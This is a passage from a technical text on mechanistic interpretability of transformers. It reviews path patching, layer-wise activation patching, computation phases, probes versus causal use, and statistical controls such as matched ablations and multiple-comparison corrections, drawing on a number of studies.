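They applied this score to induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using ordinary web text. In the usual account, an induction head in the second layer uses the record of a first-layer previous-token head to find what followed a word last time, and copies it. The researchers left only the paths in this account intact and corrupted all others through the two induction heads. They then added paths step by step:

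| Paths left intact | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The usual account | 28.2% |
| Also information about the same tokens that passes through first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Also information from a window of three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one induction head repeat earlier words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The usual account therefore correctly describes part of what these heads contribute on ordinary text but leaves out most of it. The last addition came from looking at where the third version failed. For this head, that version explained about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only about 46% on text where repeating an earlier word helps for any reason.

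The IOI circuit did poorly on a similar test. *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, which shares an author with the IOI paper, kept only the circuit's published connections between heads, separated by query, key, value and position, and let the MLPs act freely on those paths. The logit difference was 1.85, about 50% of the original, and it varied widely between prompts. The circuit had kept 87% in the earlier test, which checked the list of heads but not the connections between them. The list of heads is therefore better supported than the connections.

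#### What a high score leaves open

A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested prompts, but other paths may perform the same function. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components whose majority vote determines the output. With five such components, a hypothesis that includes any three gets a perfect score, although all five take part.

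Two paths can also cancel each other out. If one adds x to the output and the other subtracts it, corrupting both with the same input changes nothing, so the pair counts as unimportant even though corrupting either path alone would change the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this result because the pair has no joint effect on the tested text, but the two paths may not cancel on other text.

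The choice of corrupted input also limits what the test can detect. In one experiment, GPT-2 small assigned a probability of 88.1% to the next token being a number after prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-". Adding random noise to the representation of the number in the prompt, and letting the noise affect only head 5.6, lowered this probability to 82.5%. Using a different number instead of noise left it at 88.0%. This fits the researchers' guess that the head helps to recognise that the token is a number, regardless of which number it is.

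### Edges and whole paths

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines path patching as patching a single edge, and Wang and colleagues' procedure mostly fits this definition. But an edge belongs to many complete paths, and patching it changes all of them together. For example, the connection from head 7.9 to head 9.9's query carries whatever earlier components contributed to 7.9, and after 9.9 the effect can go straight to the logits or pass through later heads such as 10.7.

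An edge can therefore look unimportant even when the paths through it matter. If three paths share an edge and their effects are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.7, patching the edge gives an effect of only 0.1, assuming the effects are additive.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured this kind of cancellation in small networks that classify handwritten digits, not in language models. For each neuron, they calculated the ratio of the total size of its positive and negative effects to its net effect. This ratio was about three times as large when they split the neuron's effect into complete paths instead of edges.

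Testing every path separately is impractical. In GPT-2 small, a path from input to output can pass through one of the 12 heads in each layer or skip them all, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths, compared with 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. This count leaves out MLPs, token positions and the difference between queries, keys and values.

Even edges are often too many to patch individually. ACDC, an automated search, works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and dropping those with effects below a threshold. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also offers gradient-based methods that estimate every edge's effect from a single forward and backward pass. These methods need much less compute, but they approximate each effect instead of measuring it.

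#### Why each path doesn't have one effect

Unlimited computing power wouldn't give each path a single correct effect. Liu and colleagues show this with a small network that computes a + b − ab. Each input has a direct path to the output and another path through the product ab. If both inputs are 1 and the corrupted value is 0, the results are:

| Path | Effect of corrupting it alone | Effect of restoring it alone | Average |
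|---|---|---|---|
| a directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a through the product | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| b directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b through the product | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The network's output is 1, but the effects of corrupting one path at a time add up to 0, and the effects of restoring one path at a time add up to 2. This happens because each path through the product matters only when the other is intact, so the corruption total counts the product twice and the restoration total leaves it out.

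Liu and colleagues propose a measure that moves the input gradually from its corrupted to its clean value and adds up each path's effect along the way. In this network it gives the averages in the last column, which do add up to the output. In the earlier example with a total effect of 1.0, it would split the shared 0.1 equally, giving 0.35 to the direct route and 0.65 to the other. This is a convention for dividing the total, and it doesn't predict the effect of corrupting one particular path, which still depends on the others.

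*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* notes that standard experiments can't isolate the effect along a path if a component on that path also feeds a route around it. The residual stream makes this problem common in transformers. Researchers can avoid it by giving each path its own copy of the input and corrupting only one copy, but the size of the effect still depends on what the other copies contain.

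### Isolating Path Effects

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, developed a way to patch one complete path without making all these copies. The name stands for Isolating Path Effects. The method passes only the change caused by the previous component on to the next one. For a path that goes from a to b and then to the logits, removing the path means calculating

Δₐ = −fₐ(xₐ)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δₐ) − f_b(x_b)

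where xₐ and x_b are the components' normal inputs, and fₐ and f_b are the functions they compute. The method then adds Δ_b to the final residual stream and measures how the output changes. A longer path repeats the second step for each further component.

In the two-layer network above, f₀ outputs 2, so the first change is −2. The second layer's input falls from 3 to 1 and its output from 9 to 3, a change of −6. The network's output falls from 12 to 6, as it did when x₁ alone was changed. Only the components on the path have to run again. A second version starts with the first component's corrupted output minus its clean output, so it corrupts the path instead of removing it.

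Brunello and colleagues still needed a search to decide which paths to test. The search starts at the logits and adds earlier components one at a time, extending only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. That assumption can fail, as with the edge whose effects of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.7 add up to only 0.1. The search might drop a partial path with that combined effect before reaching the larger effects it contains.

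The researchers first compared their results with the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, leaving out the negative name movers. The method found 97.5% of the circuit's components but only 47.6% of its edges. A search that returned the whole model would score 100% on both, so these figures are weak evidence unless the circuit the method found is also small.

They also entered the method in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares how well different methods find circuits. One of its scores measures the distance between the circuits' performance and the full model's, with 0 as a perfect match:

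| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5, IOI | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching single edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Best gradient-based method on Qwen2.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Isolating Path Effects, path removed | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Isolating Path Effects, path corrupted | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Corrupting paths worked as well as patching single edges on GPT-2 small, but both path methods did poorly on Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in this deeper model. Lowering the threshold would find more, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls, so they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models.

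The benchmark also can't show whether the method identifies the right paths, because it evaluates individual edges. The researchers had to score each edge by summing the scores of all the paths containing it, which discards the information that distinguishes their method from edge patching.

### Accelerated Path Patching

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, made the search cheaper by discarding many heads before any patching begins. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, has three stages:

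1. Rank the heads with a standard pruning method, which combines the size of their weights with their activations, and keep the best.
2. Rank them again by how much their activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts, and keep the best of these too.
3. Run path patching backwards from the logits, using only heads that passed at least one of the rankings.

The first ranking keeps heads that matter but behave the same way on both prompts, and the second favours heads that respond to the information needed for the task. Together, the two rankings removed 56% of heads on average. In the third stage, an automatic rule keeps any head whose effect is unusually large compared with the others and makes it a receiver for the next round.

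The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The five tasks included IOI, completing a range of years, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. The method needed 60% to 93% less computation than path patching on all heads. They judged each circuit by corrupting every head outside it and measuring how much of the original logit difference remained.

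| Model and task | Heads, full search | Heads, faster search | Heads in both | Performance, full search | Performance, faster search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 21 | 19 | 18 | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 small, range of years | 8 | 18 | 7 | 79.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 | 92 | 92 | 92.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated text | 10 | 6 | 4 | 67.9% | 65.0% |

Across all 20 combinations of model and task, the faster search's circuits kept 70.4% of the performance on average. The paper gives 76.0% for the full search, but the circuits it lists individually average 74.6%. The average loss is modest, but some losses are large, such as the 24 points on IOI in GPT-2 large. Path patching can't recover a head that the first two stages have discarded.

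A low overlap between the two circuits isn't necessarily a failure. On repeated text in Qwen2.5-7B, they shared only four heads but performed almost equally well, and nobody has independently established which is right. Andersen and colleagues treat the full search's circuit as correct, although the one it found for completing Python documentation in the smaller Qwen model kept only 36% of the performance.

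The method also covers only attention heads, so it would miss much of a task that relies on MLPs, such as recalling facts. Because the comparison uses lists of heads, it doesn't show whether the faster search finds the same routes between them.

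## Layer-wise patching and the phases of a computation

Layer-wise patching is used to find the depth and token position at which the model holds the information that decides its answer. It is coarser than path patching, which follows an effect from one component to another. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patching of this kind before moving on to single components and paths.

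### One layer and one position at a time

The usual sweep works on the residual stream:

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the stream at every layer and position.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, replacing the stream at one layer and one position with the stored clean vector. Let everything later respond.
3. Compute the share of the logit difference that returns.
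4. Repeat for every layer and position, and plot the results as a grid.

The share in step 3 is the restoration score. With LD for the logit difference, ℓ for the layer and p for the position, it is

R(ℓ, p) = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The sweep also works in the noising direction, which can give different scores, as it does for single heads.

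Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use prompts that suit this test well. The clean prompt is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which calls for "linguist". The corrupted prompt has "actor" in place of "linguist". Invented restoration scores for a model with 32 layers might look like this:

| Stream patched after layer | First noun ("linguist") | First full stop | Final "the" |
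|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any layer) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 16 | 60% | 15% | 10% |
| 24 | 5% | 5% | 85% |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The position where patching has an effect moves from the first noun to the final token, mostly between layers 16 and 24. Patching the noun after layer 24 does little because attention has already copied the relevant information to later tokens. The vector at the noun may still contain "linguist" at that depth, but almost no later component uses it.

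The procedure itself determines the first and last rows. Before any layer has run, the prompts differ only at the noun, so restoring it turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. After the last layer, only the final position feeds the prediction. In any model that solves the task, the effect of patching will therefore move from the noun to the final position. The rows in between show where this happens, how abruptly, and whether other positions hold the information on the way. The percentages in a row needn't add up to 100%, because two positions may hold copies of the same information or may matter only together.

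Zhang and McCoy found this shift in OLMo-2-13B. *From Correlation to Cause* ran the same kind of sweep on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, covering 12 layers and 15 positions with 30 prompt pairs. Name information stayed at the token it came from until the late layers, where the prediction formed at the final position. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports a similar shift in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The effect of patching a decisive reasoning token faded in the later layers, at about the depth where patching the tokens just before the answer began to have an effect.

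### Why restoring every position tells nothing

If a researcher restores the residual stream at all positions of one layer, the rest of the run is identical to the clean run, because later layers read only that stream. The score is therefore 100% whichever layer is restored, for any model and any task.

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran this test on TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. They recovered about 100% of the clean prediction at each of the model's 18 layers and took this as consistent with a highly distributed representation. But the result would have been the same if a single number in the stream had carried all the information.

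The rule needs one qualification when a model generates an answer of several tokens. Each new token attends to the prompt's keys and values at every layer, and those below the patch are still corrupted. Restoring the prompt at a low layer therefore corrects more of these keys and values than restoring it at a high layer.

### A running total and a single addition

With aₗ and mₗ for the outputs of layer ℓ's attention and MLP, the stream after the layer is

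xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Patching xₗ replaces the running total of everything written so far at that position, while patching aₗ or mₗ replaces only one contribution to it. Suppose that layers 21 to 24 each add a quarter of the signal for the right answer at the final position. Patching the stream after each of these layers restores 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the signal, and the score stays at 100% up to the last layer. Patching single outputs restores 25% at each of the four layers and nothing elsewhere. A high score for the stream after layer 30 is therefore not evidence that layer 30 contributes anything.

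*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured both quantities while studying why models sometimes produce a word that the prompt forbids. For prompts where the model obeyed, the researchers replaced the stream at one position with the stream from a run without the instruction. This raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27, the final layer. Replacing a single layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, because the suppression had built up over several layers and no single layer's attention output accounted for it.

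In the same experiment, patching the stream at layers 0 to 17 had no effect. This doesn't show that those layers did nothing, because later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) likewise found no effect from patching the last token at layers 0 to 19, and clear effects from layer 20 onward. It also patched each layer's attention output, and separately its MLP output, at all 34 positions at once. Patching every position is a meaningful test of one output's contribution, because the rest of the stream stays corrupted.

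When single outputs have weak effects, researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda tested this on factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. Patching the layers together gave a sharper peak than adding up their separate effects. The peak stood out around layer 16 when they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject, but was two to five times lower when they swapped in a different subject. Such a peak may therefore depend a good deal on how many layers are patched together and how the prompt is corrupted.

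### What would justify speaking of a phase

A computation phase is a range of layers in which patching has one kind of effect on a task, bounded by layers where that effect changes. A restoration score that climbs from 0 to 100% isn't enough to establish a phase, because the procedure guarantees the climb. The researcher needs prompts for which rival accounts of what a layer does predict different answers. The researcher should also fix the thresholds before the sweep and check that the boundary reappears on new prompts.

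Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026; a different Gupta from the TabPFN study) argue in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models answer multiple-choice questions in two phases, first collecting the valid options and then reasoning about which to pick. To test this, they ran a model on a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied the stream at the answer position into the same layer of a run on an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after a patch at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch at a late one.

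A model without separate phases would also switch from exam answers to sentiment answers as the patch moves to later layers. After an early patch, the model still has many layers in which to read the exam question from the other tokens, while a patch at the last layer carries over the finished sentiment answer. The answers must therefore change somewhere in between. Better evidence for separate phases would be a band of layers where the patched model gives one of the two sentiment words, but not reliably the one that suited the original review. That would mean the patch had carried over the options but not the choice between them. The study counted only which task's options the answers belonged to, so it could not detect such a band.

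The researchers also estimated the boundary with TunedLens, a tool that turns intermediate states into next-token predictions. Their estimate was the first layer at which all valid options held the top ranks. This matched the switch in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B but not in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked near the top in the middle layers even though it wasn't an option.

#### Making the condition and the answer disagree

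Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, designed prompts that separate the accounts. The rule in their main prompt is to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. The number is greater than 5, so the model outputs "dog". They then patched the stream at the last token with states from other prompts, including two where the rule was swapped. If the stream carries the condition (whether the number is greater than 5), the model should apply the main prompt's rule to the copied condition. If it carries the answer, the model should output the copied answer.

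| Source of the patch | Prediction if the stream carries the condition | Prediction if it carries the answer | Changed answers, layers 20–22 | Changed answers, layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped rule, large number (answer "cat") | "dog", no change | "cat", change | 0% | 99% |
| Swapped rule, small number (answer "dog") | "cat", change | "dog", no change | 97–100% | 0% |

In Gemma-3-4B the effect reverses between layers 22 and 23. An ordinary pair of prompts would not have shown this, because with the standard rule and a small number, both accounts predict "cat", so the patch changes the answer on both sides of the boundary.

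Before running the full set of experiments, Thavarasa and Sukumar decided that a layer would count as carrying the condition if at least 60% of answers changed in the second row and at most 20% in the first. Of 18 combinations of three models and six languages, 17 passed. The exception, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, reached 57% at the layer they tested. They had picked that layer with the ordinary pair, which can't distinguish the condition from the answer. This combination also passed at a nearby layer.

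The later phase was less unified than the earlier one. The researchers trained a small subspace of the stream to switch between "dog" and "cat". It did so almost perfectly but had practically no effect on a new pair of words. So the phase describes what the stream carries from layer 23, but there may be no reusable mechanism behind it that routes conditions to answers.

#### A pointer before the answer

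*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports three kinds of patching effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that reads images and text. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the question had the form "What is the letter inside the star?" The two runs in a pair used different images and different questions, chosen so that each kind of information a patch could move would produce a different letter.

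Patching the stream at the colon just before the answer gave these results:

| Layers | Answer after the patch | What the patch moved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | The model's own letter, in at least 99.6% of cases | Nothing that affects the answer |
| 23–29 | The letter in its own image, at the place the other run had selected | A pointer to a panel |
| 30 and later | The other run's letter, in at least 95% of cases | The finished answer |

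The letters expected if the patch had moved only the requested shape, or only the layout of the image, appeared in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer.

Patching the colon has no effect up to layer 20, again because the work is happening at another token. Sixteen heads in layers 15 to 21 find the matching panel at the word "star", and another set, mostly in layers 19 to 23, carries the pointer to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked this second set from reading the text, the model kept its own answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for random heads from the same layers. The word "star" already carries the pointer weakly at layer 20, before patching the colon has any effect, so a phase belongs to a token position as well as to a range of layers.

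### Information that is present but not used

Many claims about what happens at each layer rest on probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some fact from stored activations. A successful probe shows that the information can be read out at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two on rhyming couplets. After the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model should end the next line with a word such as "night". They wanted to know whether it settles on the rhyme at the line break, before writing the second line. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyming word from the newline token. They then copied in states from a prompt that ended in "fear" and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear" instead. These figures come from patching all layers at one position:

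| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline. When one layer was patched at a time, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, and the effect of patching the newline rose to 63% at layer 33. The 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because the test used only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But a second method, which adds an average difference between rhymes to the residual stream, showed the same shift from the last word to the newline with more data.

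A rhyme can be readable at the newline even if the model doesn't use it there, because the newline attends to the last word and picks up a copy. In Qwen and Llama, patching the last word remained effective late in the network, when the newline already held its own copy of the original rhyme, and the output followed the patched word. It is therefore unlikely that these models use the newline's copy and that the intact last word hides its effect, as a backup head would.

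The handover in Gemma-3-27B also shows why layer-wise patching should come before single-head tests. Patching any single head in layers 27 to 45 at the newline had no measurable effect. Patching the five heads that attended most to the last word gave 46%, and path patching the same five gave 57%, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole stream at the best layer.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, had the advantage of a task with an explicit formula. They trained small transformers with ten layers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. For digit position D, the answer is

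⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

which suggests computing the power, then the quotient, then the remainder. Probes seemed to confirm it. At the token that gives D, they decoded the power best at layer 0 and the quotient best at layer 2 (R² = 0.96), while the answer was clearest late in the network at the output positions.

The researchers then changed what the output positions read from the D token, using activations from prompts with a different N, B or D. The quotient depends on all three, so if the outputs read it there, each change should have altered the answer. Changing N or B altered no answers, while changing D produced the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The outputs were reading the digit position from this token, not the quotient. A wider search found that N, B and D mostly reach the outputs by separate routes and combine late. A phase diagram drawn from the probes would have described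 a calculation that the model doesn't appear to perform along this route. The probes could also decode much of the same information from the networks before training.

### Facts that several sets of layers can supply

A common account divides factual recall into two phases. In the early and middle layers, MLPs add facts about an entity to the residual stream at the entity's last token, and later layers move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the first phase more closely, using 2,000 prompts per model such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

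They first froze the entity's stream at one layer and fed the same vector to all later layers. The earliest layer at which freezing preserved the answer was on average 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B (of 32 layers) and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B (of 36). They then looked for layers that the entity could skip by passing its stream from one layer directly to a later one and giving the layers in between activations from another entity, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still output "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary.

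The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better than Llama. In Llama, the average path used about 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to its endpoint, and a third of the paths skipped at least one layer. In Qwen, the average path used about 7 of 9 layers, and 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one.

The evidence for redundancy is stronger. When the researchers let the search continue past the usual endpoint, they found a different working set of layers for 80.1% of prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path also worked with the end of the other. Since the search was greedy and tried only two endpoints, it probably missed other paths.

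Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the models use the deeper paths in an ordinary run. The depth also depends on the replacement method. Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 13.93 on average when the skipped layers received another entity's activations, and at layer 17.73 when they received a copy of the entity's own last computed state, although the paths contained about as many layers in both cases. Repeating the test with a second kind of replacement is therefore a useful check on any reported layer boundary.

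The entity's final state was often not enough either. When the researchers gave it to all later layers but filled the earlier ones with the wrong entity's activations, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Other tokens had needed to read the entity at earlier layers. Loading the fact and passing it on therefore overlap, at least for many prompts.

### Early repair and late signs of failure

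In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) asked which layers are responsible when typos and similar noise make a model fail. For questions that a model answered correctly without the noise but wrongly with it, they restored the clean state at one layer at a time. This helped most at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama 3 8B.

The researchers also compared how far the noise moved the residual stream in questions the model got wrong and in those it still got right. In Phi-3.5, the two groups were almost indistinguishable up to layer 14 for most kinds of noise. They separated at layers 20 to 27, and the difference peaked in the final layers, 28 to 32.

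These results are compatible because typos enter at the bottom of the network. Restoring an early state removes the damage before it spreads, while the late layers show its accumulated effects. Neither result identifies a phase in which the failure happens. The procedure may also favour early layers when a model writes out its reasoning over many tokens, since restoring the prompt at a low layer corrects more of the prompt states those tokens attend to.

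As a check, Labiosa and colleagues restored all layers at once and treated a model's results as exploratory if this repaired fewer than 80% of its failures. Only two of their five main models passed. In those two, patching helped least at the layers that the noise changed most, with correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. But neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. For the same reason, a smooth rise across ten layers in any layer-wise curve is much weaker evidence than ten independent measurements.

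### Ablation and patching peaks in TabPFN

Ablation and patching can also have their largest effects at different layers. In the TabPFN study, Gupta and colleagues gave the model tables in which the target was a·b + c and tested the three column-comparing heads in each layer. For Head 2, the damage from ablation peaked at layer 0 (0.076 standard deviations) and the effect of patching peaked at layer 6 (0.228). They conclude that the head is most necessary at one layer but can restore the most at another.

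But "Head 2" only gives a head's position within its layer. Heads with the same number in different layers normally have separate weights, so 0.2 and 6.2 are no more closely related than 0.2 and 6.1. Removing one head does the most damage, and restoring a different one helps the most. This is unsurprising because the two tests measure different things. For example, zeroing the invented head that writes 8 on every IOI prompt did great damage, but patching it had no effect.

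The claim that Head 2's main layer shifts with the task is also weak because a second task with 50 columns produced similar ablation effects at two layers: 0.074 at layer 16, the peak, and 0.066 at layer 0. A small change in the data could move the peak back to layer 0.

### Sharp boundaries and overlapping work

The evidence that a computation proceeds in phases is strongest for a single token position on a single task. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, patches near the end of the prompt moved different kinds of information at different depths, on prompts where a different result was possible. The evidence is weaker for a whole model, because other tokens may be at a different stage at the same depth and other layers may be able to perform the same computation.

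Even at one token, phases can overlap or be separated by several layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced how Llama adds a number of days to a weekday. The number reached the last token at layer 15 and the starting day probably at layer 18, which is also about where the result appeared. The inputs were still arriving when the answer formed, and patching the last token could not change the starting day alone at any layer. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, Thavarasa and Sukumar found that the condition was clearest at layer 23 but the answer took over only at layer 30.

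The early layers are often the hardest to divide into phases. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between a base model and a further-trained version to find where the difference in their behaviour arises. From layer 14 onward, the positions after the text under discussion carried the difference. Below layer 12, swapping all positions had the clearest effect, and swapping the instruction before the text transferred about as much of the difference as swapping the positions after it. The researchers tested 12 layers because an earlier test at only two could have missed effects confined to other layers.

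Some sharp boundaries may also come from measuring an effect by the number of answers that change. Suppose the signal for the copied answer grows evenly at the final token, from 0% of its full strength at layer 20 to 100% at layer 30. The model's top choice changes when the signal passes about half, so the share of changed answers jumps from 0% to 100% around layer 25, while the restoration score rises by 10 points per layer. Plotting both measures would distinguish an abrupt change in the computation from a gradual one that crosses a threshold.

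## Is the effect specific to the task, and does it recur?

When researchers remove some heads and the model gets worse at a task, they may be making any of three claims:

- Removing the heads harms the task.
- Removing them harms the task more than removing comparable heads would.
- Removing them harms this task more than it harms other tasks.

Suppose removing five heads lowers accuracy on a copying task by 30 points. If removing random sets of five heads from the same layers lowers it by 28 points, the chosen five matter little more than other heads in those layers. If removing the random sets lowers it by only 3 points, but removing the chosen heads also lowers accuracy by 30 points on every other task, the chosen heads are important to the model but not specific to copying. Huang found strong evidence that removing five heads in GPT-2 small does more damage than removing matched heads,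 but only weak evidence that the damage is specific to copying.

### Finding comparable parts

A matched control shares some property with the chosen heads, so that this property alone can't explain the damage.

| Control | What it keeps the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Number of heads | Losing any heads does this much damage |
| Layer-matched | Number of heads in each layer | All heads in these layers matter |
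| Type-matched | Number of heads and number of MLPs | MLPs matter more than heads |
| Behaviour-matched | Layer and a measured behaviour, such as attention to an image | All heads that behave this way matter |
| Size-matched disturbance | The place and size of the change to the residual stream | Any change of this size here does damage |

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used a demanding version of this comparison, matching each selected head to others in its layer with similar measurable properties. The 200 comparison sets had effects between −0.023 and +0.056, compared with 1.092 for the selected heads.

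The usual p-value for such a comparison depends on how many of the n random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set. If b of them do, then

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

The smallest possible p depends on the number of random sets drawn. It is 0.048 with 20 sets and 0.004 with 250. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) used 20 sets for most of its comparisons in Qwen3-VL-8B. One set of 100 heads beat all 20 random sets matched by layer and by attention to the image, but did not beat all 20 matched by layer alone. An extra matching criterion should normally make a control harder to beat, so 20 sets may have been too few.

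*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compared the selected heads with 100 random sets of heads in each of four models. Removing the selected heads cut the measured effect by 12% to 24%. Removing a random set changed it by close to zero on average, and none of the 400 random sets reduced it as much as the selected heads did.

### Double dissociation

Comparing damage across tasks is harder, because one task may simply be more fragile than another. A double dissociation avoids this problem. It needs a set of heads S_A for task A, a set S_B for task B, and two results:

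D_A(S_A) > D_A(S_B)

D_B(S_B) > D_B(S_A)

Here D_A(S) is the damage to task A from removing S. Each line compares two removals on the same task, so the tasks can differ in difficulty or scale. Both lines are necessary because the first can hold only because S_A matters more in general, as when removing S_A lowers the score by 30 points on both tasks and removing S_B lowers it by 10 on both.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a given token in the prompt. After the other, it must recall the answer from a table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads in layers 1 to 3 impaired copying but not recall, and removing the MLPs in those layers impaired recall but not copying.

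Circuits from larger language models can fail this kind of test. Li and Subramani measured how much more performance on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. A circuit that isn't specific to its task can still matter more than a random set of the same size. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance clearly more than removing a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs.

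Most of the overlap between tasks came from MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 17 components shared by all six circuits were 14 of the model's 28 MLPs and only 3 of its 672 heads. One of these heads attends 7.9 times as much to the start-of-text marker as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attend to the relevant words whatever the task. The result is therefore a reason for caution about whole MLPs more than about lists of heads. The difference between circuits could also be near zero if removing either one damages the model so badly that accuracy falls to its minimum.

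Addition was an exception. Removing the components of its circuit that weren't shared with another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with an average difference of 29.4 points. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. The task's circuit covered a median of 3.9% of the neurons in a single prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for circuits made of heads and MLPs.

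### How many effects appear by chance

At a 5% threshold, one test in 20 gives a positive result when there is no effect. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would flag about 7 by chance (0.05 × 144 = 7.2), and testing all 10,296 pairs would flag about 515. If the 144 tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 for single heads and 0.000005 for pairs. The slightly less strict Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive.

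The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05k/m, where k is its rank, and flags that result and every one before it.

Comparing a single head with randomly drawn heads can't give a small enough p-value. Each head in GPT-2 small has only 143 others to compare it with, so its p-value can't fall below 1/144, or about 0.007. Researchers can get smaller p-values from the variation between prompts, but these show only that ablating the head does some damage, not that it does more damage than ablating comparable heads.

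Testing one set chosen in advance, as Huang did with separate halves of the prompts, avoids most of the problem.

### One procedure, four tasks and three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, applied the same procedure to four tasks: IOI, completing a range of years, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a named person lives in. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model whose layers each send a token to 8 of 64 small MLPs. The other two are dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

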